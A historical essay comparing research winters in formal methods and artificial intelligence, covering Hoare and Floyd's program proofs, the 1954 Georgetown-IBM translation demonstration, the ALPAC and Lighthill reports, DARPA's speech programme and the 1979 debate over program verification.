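# Research winters in formal methods and in artificial intelligence, and whether either field now matches its claims to its results

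## The two fields and what counts as a winter

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, building and checking software and hardware. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do tasks that otherwise require human perception or thought. Both fields took shape in the decades after the Second World War, and the US Department of Defense paid for much of the early work in both. Researchers in each field made large promises, some of which failed and others of which were fulfilled decades late, and funding and reputations suffered. People in computing call a period of such losses a winter, though they disagree about how many there were, and some historians and practitioners deny that particular ones happened.

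### Formal methods

Most programmers check a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the output. After enough successes the programmer "believes that it will always work", as the British computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote in 1969. Formal methods aim to replace that belief with an argument that the program is correct.

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. Haigh explains in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* that a specification describes to a human what a program should change, while the program gives a computer exact instructions for doing it. For example, one specification can cover sorting programs that work in many different ways.

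Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, supplied a notation that people still use. P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. Here is about the smallest example possible:

- Precondition: x ≥ 0
- Program: x := x + 1
- Postcondition: x > 0

The middle line adds one to the number stored as x. Hoare's rule for such a line works backwards from the postcondition, x > 0. Replacing x with its new value, x + 1, gives x + 1 > 0, which must be true before the line runs. The remaining step is to show that x + 1 > 0 whenever x ≥ 0, which follows from basic arithmetic. This proof covers every starting value of x from zero up, which testing could never do.

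But computers do not do school arithmetic. They store numbers in a fixed amount of space, so there is a largest number, which Hoare called max. He listed three things that might happen when a program adds one to max. The machine might halt the program, in which case the statement is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. It might leave the number at max, and the postcondition still holds. Or it might wrap around to zero, in which case x ends at 0 and the postcondition is false.

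The proof's reasoning is correct, but it assumes that adding one always gives a bigger number, which is false on the third kind of machine. The remedy is to state that assumption by changing the precondition to "x is at least 0 and less than max". An assumption here is any condition that a proof takes for granted about the inputs, the hardware, or the compiler, which is the program that translates the code people write into machine instructions.

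People who "use formal methods" vary widely in how much of this they do. Bowen's *Formal Methods* sorts the practice into levels. Some teams write a formal specification and stop there, which is cheap and helps with testing. Others develop the program from the specification and write proofs as they go. At the top level, a theorem-proving tool checks the proofs, which is expensive and hard to scale. Many such tools are proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write proofs that the computer checks step by step. A company that only wrote a specification can therefore truthfully say it used formal methods on a product, even though it proved nothing about it.

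### Artificial intelligence

*The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, edited by Earnest (1973), gives a good period definition of artificial intelligence. The report, from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the field's founding centres, describes the ultimate goal as making a computer "perceive, understand and act in ways now only possible for humans".

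From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers tried to build intelligent machines by writing knowledge into them by hand. In this approach, called symbolic AI, a computer manipulates symbols according to coded rules. To build an expert system, the commercial form of symbolic AI, an engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer could trace the rules that led to it and ask the specialist what to change.

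That works for a narrow subject but is harder for ordinary language. A standard classroom example pairs "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun in the second, a system has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Somebody has to write down that fact and all the others like it.

The alternative was to have the computer learn patterns from examples. The historian Thomas Haigh describes an early case in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the 1970s, a speech recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to encode grammar and instead counted which words tend to follow which. Their largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech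 drawn from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though each sentence took a mainframe all night.

Neural networks take the same approach much further. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. Neural networks became central to the field after one won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Today's large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text.

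People no longer have to write the rules. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) notes that the knowledge in a large model is extensive but uncurated, and that its weights are difficult if not impossible for people to examine. People therefore mostly have to test such a system to find out what it can do, which is why so many claims about AI now rest on test scores.

### Common origins

Formal methods and artificial intelligence began closer together than they look now. In 1956 the Logic Theory Machine, a program by the AI founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved its first theorem, that any proposition that implies its own negation is false. A reviewer in American Scientist called this "hardly an earthshaking novelty", but a computer had produced the proof. *The automation of proof* (Mackenzie, 1995) traces several strands of work on computer proof. The first, driven by a commitment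 to artificial intelligence, tried to imitate how people deduce.

If computers could help prove theorems, they could also help prove theorems about programs. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967), the paper on which Hoare built, already contained this idea. The programmer would mark a few points in the program with statements that ought to be true there. A second program would fill in the rest and try to verify it by "mechanical theorem-proving techniques". In his first footnote, Floyd acknowledges support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US defence research agency that became DARPA in the early 1970s. ARPA was also AI's main backer.

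The two fields shared a laboratory at Stanford, so a change of attitude at ARPA, which funded it, could hurt both. The laboratory spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money between 1963 and 1973. Its staff built a robot arm that could assemble a car's water pump, a speech recogniser, a theorem prover, and LCF, Robin Milner's proof-checking program. The laboratory's report lists the work on program proof among its main accomplishments and describes the aim as "replacing debugging by computer checking of proofs".

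### Promises, claims and results

A promise is a statement that a field or product will achieve something by a later time. A claim is a statement that someone has already achieved something. A result is what a proof, test or deployment showed. People often switch between the three, sometimes within a paragraph.

In 1958, Simon and Newell promised that "within ten years a digital computer" would be the world's chess champion. They also claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and one of the results behind this claim was the Logic Theory Machine. The chess promise came true in the sense that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost thirty years late.

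Simon and Newell called their statements predictions, but Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that they worked as promises. A promise commits the speaker to a future course of action, and Garvey thinks these statements did so because they helped persuade the newly formed ARPA to pay for AI. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained at the time that they were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to warn society of what was coming.

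That reply has some merit, since a field that never says where it is heading gives funders nothing to judge. But funding also rewards escalating promises. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that AI researchers had promised ARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

Claims become inaccurate for a different reason, which is that accurate ones are awkward to say. A formal proof shows that program P meets specification S under assumptions A, but people shorten this to "P is correct", leaving out both A and S.

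Hoare's own 1969 example shows why a proof's conditions matter. It is a short program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. In twelve lines, Hoare proved that when the program finishes, the quotient times y plus the remainder equals x, and the remainder is smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare wrote that the property he proved was necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Someone who had heard only that he proved a division program correct might wrongly assume that it always finishes.

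The specification can also be wrong. Bowen distinguishes verification, which is checking that the program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification is the right one. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Practitioners have known this since at least 1990, when J.A. Hall published a list of seven myths of formal methods, the first of which was that they can guarantee perfect software.

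In AI, the accurate claim is usually that a system got a certain score on a test, but people retell it as a claim that the system can do the job. Generations of AI students learned about the demonstration of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program at MIT. It answered typed questions and obeyed commands about toy blocks on a simulated table, and in the published dialogue it seemed to understand English. Winograd later said that the dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program had never worked reliably, even within its world of blocks.

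A system can also do well on the test and still make little difference to the job. Senator gives the example of the medical expert systems of the 1980s. Solving diagnosis did not help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of what they do.

Overstatement is easier to catch in formal methods than in AI. The claim "P is correct" leaves out details that are mostly stated in the theorem, where anyone with the training can look them up, although few customers have that training. The claim "X can do the job" leaves out the parts of the job that the test didn't cover, and usually nobody has listed them.

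### How to tell a winter

A winter is a lasting fall in a field's funding and reputation that follows unmet promises. The term comes from AI researchers, who by 1984 were warning of an "AI winter" (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). The name was a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

The most obvious evidence of a winter is a fall in grants, then in sales and investment where there are products. Membership of professional groups and conference attendance show whether people are leaving, and publications show whether the work continues. Public standing is harder to measure, but prizes, university courses and mentions in print give some idea of it.

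A field's funding can shrink while its membership grows. The 1970s are the standard example. ARPA's easy money for a few elite AI laboratories dried up, and many accounts call the period a winter. But Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main US society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

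Even the slump after the late 1980s, which hardly anyone disputes, was uneven. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and grants became harder to get. But in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses. Haigh adds that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily over the same years.

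It is harder to judge whether formal methods had a winter, because the field's standing has so rarely matched its use in industry. *Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) describes decades of strong belief and many individual successes with no real change in how industry develops software. In *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (Computer Things, 2021), the software writer Hillel Wayne denies that the field had a winter after 1996, arguing that industry had never been interested, so there was no interest to lose, and that academic research carried on at about the same pace. A University of Washington lecturer's slides, *Formal methods*, do describe a heavy drop in interest in the late 1970s and the 1980s, which the lecturer blamed on the failure of correctness proofs to live up to their promises. Both accounts could be right, since they cover different decades.

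Changes in terminology also make winters harder to measure. After the expert systems market collapsed, companies went on automating decisions with coded rules but called it business logic. Researchers who worked on neural networks called their field machine learning, partly because "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassment. A count of papers or grants under the heading of AI would miss all of this work. Formal methods has a similar problem in good times. Haigh observes that once a daunting mathematical technique becomes the basis of a widely used tool, people stop calling it a formal method. The field can therefore lose credit for its successes and look smaller than it is.

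A fall in funding is a winter only if disappointment with the field contributed to it, and this can be hard to establish. In 1973, amid Vietnam-era worries about military influence on universities, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. That reduced funding for AI, and it would have done so even if the field had kept all its promises.

Four questions make it possible to compare episodes as different as machine translation in the 1950s and provably safe AI in 2026:

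1. What did people promise or claim?
2. What did they deliver?
3. What happened to the money?
4. How did the field restate its claims afterwards?

The last question gets the least attention, though it bears most directly on whether a field has learned anything. After a disappointment, researchers can narrow their claims and state their assumptions, or they can keep the old claims and either rename the work or wait for new funders who do not remember the disappointment.

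## Machine translation, the Lighthill report and the 1970s

Many accounts of AI's history put its first winter between 1974 and 1980. In the usual version, the founders promised thinking machines in the 1950s, failed to deliver them, and lost their funding after a damning British report in 1973. American agencies did give up on machine translation, the British research council did lose confidence in AI, and the best-known American laboratories did lose money. It is less clear that the whole field suffered, or that broken promises caused all of the losses.

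### What AI's founders promised

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that launched AI under that name, was fairly careful. Its organisers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Herbert Simon, who attended, was already claiming more. Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, quote his description of the Logic Theory Machine from early 1956: "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine."

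Simon went much further in 1960, in a passage that Haigh reprints in Communications of the ACM. He forecast that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". He expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade. As machines replaced professionals, he expected fewer scientists and executives and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts drive elephants).

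The forecast's deadline passed in 1985, when organisations still needed people for almost everything. Over-optimism was normal in computing, and Haigh points out that the era's hopeful predictions about graphics and databases eventually came true. AI's predictions did not, and the field was poorly placed to withstand the disappointment because it needed large, expensive computers, had almost nothing to sell, and relied on a few government sponsors. Its researchers had to keep convincing the same few officials that a spectacular success was close.

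### The 1954 translation demonstration

Those officials lost patience with machine translation first. It had begun with a demonstration in New York on January 7, 1954, when IBM and linguists from Georgetown University fed more than sixty Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed an English version of each in six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success".

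The machine had a glossary of 250 Russian words and six rules, which used numbered tags on the words. Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order, "gyeneral mayor", so the linguists gave "gyeneral" the tag 21 and "mayor" the tag 110. When the computer reached a word tagged 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one it printed the two words in reverse. Another rule dealt with the Russian word "o", which can mean "about" or "of". A tag on "nauka" (science) made the computer print "of", so "nauka o" came out as "science of".

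These rules handled every sentence in the demonstration, but the linguists had built the rules, the glossary and the test together, and nobody had tried the method on text they had not prepared. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, but he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important subject areas of several languages. Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a computer designed for translation within three to five years. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the small experiment raised expectations of high-quality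 automatic translation in the near future.

### The ALPAC report

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, paid for most of the American work that followed. After about a decade, they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), has 34 pages of text and much longer appendices, which contain most of the evidence.

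One member, the psychologist John Carroll, tested translation quality using passages from a Russian book in six English versions, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without knowing where each one came from. Eighteen other raters, who read scientific Russian, did the same. Among the undergraduates, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study".

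A separate study tested how well readers understood translations. In physics, people who read raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Correcting the output by hand (postediting) narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 percent.

But postediting removed the saving. The Air Force ran the largest machine translation service, and its postedited output cost about $36 per thousand Russian words. Its own translators cost $40 and its contractors $33. The government's Joint Publications Research Service, which used freelance translators, charged the equivalent of $21.60. It was also quicker, promising 50 pages in 15 days, while the average Air Force machine translation took 109 days.

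Raw machine output cost only $7.63 per thousand words, $13.97 less than the freelance service. Based on Carroll's experiment, ALPAC assumed that raw output took twice as long to read. This wasted about 80 cents of each reader's time, so the saving disappeared at the eighteenth reader. With the 21 percent slowdown from the comprehension study, the break-even point moves to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, which makes raw output look much better for specialised documents. It would still have been uneconomical at one agency, which sent about nine in ten of its translations to 175 readers.

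ALPAC also asked whether anyone needed machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation".

The most damaging evidence was a comparison of recent machine translations with those of 1954. ALPAC printed samples from four systems of 1964 and 1965, all translating the same Russian article about space biology. The Air Force system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. A system at a European research centre in Italy called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". ALPAC then printed some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read than the later samples.

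Hutchins (1996) objects that ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 program with four later systems was unfair. The 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems faced general text with no chance to update their dictionaries, and two of them were still prototypes. This is a fair criticism of how ALPAC ranked the systems, but it does not justify what the field had promised, since the sponsors had been paying for translation of general text all along.

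ALPAC also defined machine translation strictly, counting only useful output produced "without recourse to human translation or editing", so any postedited system failed. Slocum (1984), in *Machine Translation*, points out that professional translation services revise nearly all human translations meant for publication, so human translators would fail the same test.

### What translation research lost

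ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at $19.8 million over about ten years. About $11.9 million came from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million. ALPAC's total includes $1.36 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, and Air Force grants that may have gone largely to computer equipment.

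The committee still wanted the government to fund the study of language by computer as a science, without judging it by "any immediate or foreseeable contribution to practical translation". It also wanted money for practical aids, such as the computer-made glossaries of technical terms that the West German armed forces printed for each document. In a small trial, translators who worked without these glossaries took 66 percent longer on average.

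The academy's reviewers worried that officials would notice only the negative half. So Pierce added a figure of $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres, and the academy printed it at the front. Even so, according to Slocum, the government adopted all the recommendations except the increase in long-term research. The United States had three government-funded translation projects left by 1973 and none by late 1975. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was almost shameful.

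ALPAC only partly caused the collapse. It ended a programme that was already losing its sponsors and made it very hard for anyone to start another. Nelson (1967), writing in Science soon after the report came out, said that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. The Georgetown project had received nothing since 1963, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended before the report was published. The Air Force's own figures show a less steady decline. Its annual spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964, then dropped back to $680,000.

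Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, called the funding cut timely because existing projects had largely exhausted what was possible with the computers and linguistics of the day. But Troike disputed ALPAC's verdict on the usefulness of machine translation, because scientists at two research centres who could choose between human and machine translation had chosen the machine. At one of these, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations, which cost no less than human ones but arrived sooner.

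R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project by 1967, told Nelson that exaggerated claims had soured many people on machine translation. He then predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four to five years. In 1954, Dostert had predicted three to five years.

Others set the more useful goal of translation good enough for its users' purposes. Slocum reports that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the field's best-known critic, eventually dropped his strong opposition and accepted that only users could define "high quality", each for their own purpose. By 1984 companies were selling systems that used the mid-1960s technology ALPAC had condemned. Buyers asked whether the output was good enough to revise and whether the whole operation saved money.

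### The Lighthill report

ALPAC's verdict soon became evidence against the rest of AI. In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He listed machine translation as its "most notorious" disappointment and cited ALPAC's report. The council published his survey the next year with replies from other scientists, so the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) gives both sides of the argument.

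Lighthill explained that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's view. The Stanford AI founder John McCarthy adds in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the request came from Brian Flowers, the council's head, who needed help deciding on grants. The Edinburgh researchers were also pressing the council to buy them an American computer, the DEC10. Haigh writes more bluntly in *Communications of the ACM* that the council wanted to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. These explanations are compatible, since a council with doubts about its largest applicant had good reason to ask somebody outside the field. Lighthill spent two months on the job.

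He sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: replacing people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- C, computer-based study of the central nervous system: using computers to build and test theories about brains and behaviour.
- B, a bridge between the other two, which he identified with building robots: machines that imitate human abilities such as vision, language and common-sense problem solving, without doing any useful job.

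Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and thought A belonged with engineering and C with biology and psychology. He thought B was failing. Since only B joined A to C, its failure meant there was no single field of artificial intelligence to fund.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has ten choices at every step, looking five steps ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and ten steps ahead means checking ten billion. A computer ten times faster can look just one step further in the same time. General problem-solving programs therefore failed as problems grew, and he noted that the programs that worked relied on detailed human knowledge of one subject. After some 25 years of effort, chess programs played like good county club players in England,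 and most of their skill came from people's judgments about which positions were strong.

Mathematical results from the 1970s supported Lighthill. Computer scientists learned to classify problems by difficulty and found that many of AI's central problems were NP-complete or harder. For NP-complete problems, the time every known method takes can grow explosively with the size of the problem.

Lighthill considered the best counterexample of the day, SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that conversed about toy blocks. He called the work brilliant but doubted that it would extend beyond its tiny world, because of combinatorial explosion. Winograd later admitted that the program had never worked reliably even there, which rather supports Lighthill's doubt.

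Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the main reply, arguing that B should stand for basic research. He said this research had its own aim, to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, and that it was hard to see how automation and brain modelling could flourish without it. The central disagreement was whether general principles of intelligence exist and people can find them by building things. If so, dividing the money between engineers and biologists would end the search. Lighthill argued that 25 years of trying had turned up little sign of such principles.

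Lighthill's criticism appealed to people partly because AI researchers were still making the promises he complained about. In 1972, respected scientists had written to him predicting all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000. He replied that nobody should expect a general learning system with a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and he was right. He also wrongly predicted that AI would split apart within 25 years. Researchers founded an American national association for AI in 1979, and the field kept its name.

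In Britain the report led to a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among academics and the funding body, according to an online edition, and this lasted almost a decade. It gave the council its grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, but the published version does not show what Lighthill thought of the work there, because he removed his specific comments on British research. Work continued on a smaller scale until a 1982 review led to new government money under the Alvey programme.

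The historian Jon Agar reinterpreted the episode in 2020. In Haigh's summary, AI researchers had benefited from blurred categories, which let them present a narrow achievement as a step towards general intelligence. The same blurring left them exposed to a critic who asked how the two were connected. A program that won at draughts showed only that a machine could play draughts, so a funder who had paid for it as progress towards a thinking machine could reasonably feel cheated. On this reading, Lighthill's three categories mattered more than his list of failures, because people then had to say which kind of work they were doing.

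### ARPA's new rules and the speech programme

The shift in the United States had a different cause. ARPA had supported a few well-connected groups without competitive review or specific deliverables. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had been on the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He gave MIT large sums, went back to its faculty, and later returned to ARPA for a second term. These ties look far too close now, though the same funding methods helped produce the internet.

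Haigh writes that after the 1973 law tied ARPA's funding to military needs, the funding came with more conditions, and responsibility for basic research moved towards the NSF. This shift was bad for AI laboratories, because the NSF had made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

ARPA had already started to ask for more precise results. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell wrote down what a speech understanding system should do before anyone built one. Within five years it had to:

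- accept connected speech from many speakers;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a grammar suited to one limited task;
- get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time;
- use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

Contrast this with Simon's forecast. An outsider could check every line of it.

Carnegie Mellon University and two companies won the contracts, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy performed best. The programme's steering committee reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977) that Harpy accepted speech from five speakers, interpreted a 1,000-word vocabulary and got 91 percent of sentences right. If those sentences were entirely right, Harpy misunderstood at most 9 percent, so it met the target, though counting five speakers as "many speakers" is rather generous.

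The limited task also helped a great deal. A 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, but a grammar that permits only certain words at each point rules out nearly all of them. Harpy's score was for sentences that fitted its grammar, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle ordinary conversation.

The programme ended on schedule in 1976, and DARPA did not restart American speech funding until the mid-1980s. The best system had met the targets, so poor results cannot explain the gap. Judging by the timing, the most likely explanation is that a system limited to five speakers and a fixed grammar was still far from a military product when DARPA had to justify its spending by military needs. If so, the researchers lost their funding despite meeting their commitment, because they had promised a technical milestone and the agency now needed something it could use. IBM,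 which paid for its own speech research, continued it through those years.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh's case against a first winter rests mainly on the membership of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year, slightly faster than in the four years before the Lighthill report. The growth of computing as a whole doesn't account for this, since the parent association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By the end of that period, one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

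Haigh attributes the mismatch to who wrote those histories. The laboratories that had received large contracts through informal agreements felt the cuts most, and their staff and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Elsewhere, AI was spreading to universities that had never received ARPA money.

This is good evidence of interest in AI, and it refutes the idea that people were leaving the field, but it is weak evidence about funding. Joining a special interest group costs little, and the group's own bulletin described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Such people could join without holding an AI grant. Membership could have nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978 even if total American funding for AI had stayed flat, in which case funding per member would have fallen by almost two thirds. The membership of an American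 society also does not show what happened to a laboratory in Edinburgh. Settling the question of funding would take grant totals by year and by institution, which Haigh does not offer.

Haigh's own account also gives evidence on the other side. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI researchers. After Newell and Simon shared the award in 1975, no AI researcher won it for 19 years, while theoretical computer scientists won it nine times. Awards lag behind research, so this gap may partly reflect doubts that formed in the 1970s.

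Haigh argues that the figures do not support a "broadly based" winter. This claim is narrower than the article's title, and it holds up. If a winter requires a lasting fall in both funding and standing after promises go unmet, American machine translation had one that began before 1966, and British AI had one from 1973 until the early 1980s. In American AI as a whole, funding tightened at the richest laboratories, partly because of the Vietnam War, while the number of people interested in the field nearly tripled.

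Those people were also working on somewhat different problems. In the 1970s researchers moved away from general methods of reasoning and towards ways of storing knowledge about particular subjects. Haigh thinks this was partly a response to critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum. Lighthill had similarly reported that programs succeeded when programmers gave them a lot of human knowledge about a narrow field. Companies began to pay for such programs in the early 1980s.

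## Program proof and its critics, 1969–1989

While ARPA was growing stricter with AI, it was also funding research on how to prove programs correct. The researchers promised reliable programs rather than thinking machines. In 1979 three computer scientists argued in print that nobody would ever keep that promise, and the dispute that followed lasted more than thirty years.

### What Floyd and Hoare promised

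Floyd's claims in 1967 were modest. He wanted a rigorous standard for proofs about programs, including proofs that a program stops, and he made no forecast about industry. He credited his proof methods to ideas of Gorn and Alan Perlis, and Perlis was one of the three critics in 1979.

In the closing pages of his 1969 paper, Hoare wrote that testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project, and that the errors it missed could lead to "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war". He expected the advantages of proof to outweigh its difficulties eventually, and he thought proof would help with reliability, documentation and moving programs between computers. Once people had established "with mathematical certainty" that the program, the compiler and the hardware were correct, he argued, they could predict the program's results with a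 confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics.

Hoare set no date for this, warned that proving would be hard even for very good programmers, and thought it might work only for quite simple designs. Others were less careful. McCarthy (1978), in *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, called the fact that people still debugged programs "a continuing disgrace to anyone who thinks mathematically". The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. But Gerhart (1978), in *Program Verification in the 1980s*, an ARPA-funded report, treated proofs as a necessary complement to testing.

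### Proving a loop

Hoare's division program shows what the method can do. To divide x by y, it sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y is no bigger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Here is the program dividing 17 by 5:

| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5 × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The loop stops there because 5 is bigger than 2, and the answer is 3 remainder 2. The last column never changes. A statement that stays true on every pass is a loop invariant, and the invariant here is x = r + y × q. The proof has three steps:

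1. Before the loop starts, r is x and q is 0, so r + y × q is x.
2. Suppose the invariant holds before some pass. The pass turns r into r − y and q into q + 1. The new total is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which multiplies out to r + y × q, so it is still x.
3. The loop ends only when y is bigger than r. The invariant still holds at that point, so x = r + y × q and the remainder is smaller than y.

These steps cover only runs that finish. Floyd's method for proving that the loop ends is to find a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever. Here that quantity can be r, which falls by y on each pass and never goes below zero, provided the precondition requires y to be at least 1.

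### A sorting program that returns zeros

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the specification requires only that each number in the output be at least as big as the one before it. A program that ignores the numbers in its input and returns a list of zeros of the same length meets this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. Given 3, 1, 2, the program returns 0, 0, 0.

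The specification for the sorting program omitted the requirement that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the same values appear would still allow a program to turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 2. Most people would catch this mistake in a sorting program because they already know what sorting is, but they would be much less likely to catch a similar one in a payroll system.

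### The 1979 attack

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". After they presented an earlier version at a conference in January 1977, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wondered whether its "venom" had to do with their heavy involvement with APL, a programming language. Communications of the ACM published the full article in May 1979 and eleven letters about it in November, under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the article for an anthology of classic papers, a colleague still complained of "polemical overreach".

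De Millo, Lipton and Perlis began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Mathematicians rarely write out a proof as a chain of purely logical steps. They sketch the idea for colleagues, referees read the written version, and others use the theorem in their own work and find that it holds up. Mathematicians need this scrutiny because published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. American and Japanese groups once announced contradictory results in topology, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in either. Program proofs don't get this scrutiny, so on this view they cannot earn the same trust.

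One of the letters came from W.D. Maurer, a verification researcher at George Washington University, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argued that mathematicians publish mistakes because they don't have computers check their proofs. Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, was willing to accept the human standard of proof and asked why the ACM did not apply it to programs. The issue containing the attack also included the society's two-page policy on the programs it would publish, which covered indentation and comments but did not ask authors to show that their programs were correct.

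Vardi later gave a better answer in *Program Verification*. He grants that proofs need a social process, but a proof assistant such as Isabelle checks every step with a small logical core, so people need to scrutinise only the core. This also addresses another letter-writer's worry about who verifies the verifier. The approach works for proofs, but nobody has found an equivalent small core for specifications.

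The critics also thought that program proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer feeding in a 300-line package and getting back 20,000 lines of verification, and said that anyone who ran into the hall to share it would become a social pariah. Maurer offered a counterexample. A colleague could not see why a sorting program of about a dozen lines must stop, since its position in the list kept moving back and forth. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he realised that they should count the pairs of numbers that were out of order, and he rushed back to say so. The critics replied that this supported their point because the program was short and clean, and asked whether he would have turned the car around for a report-writing routine in an accounting package.

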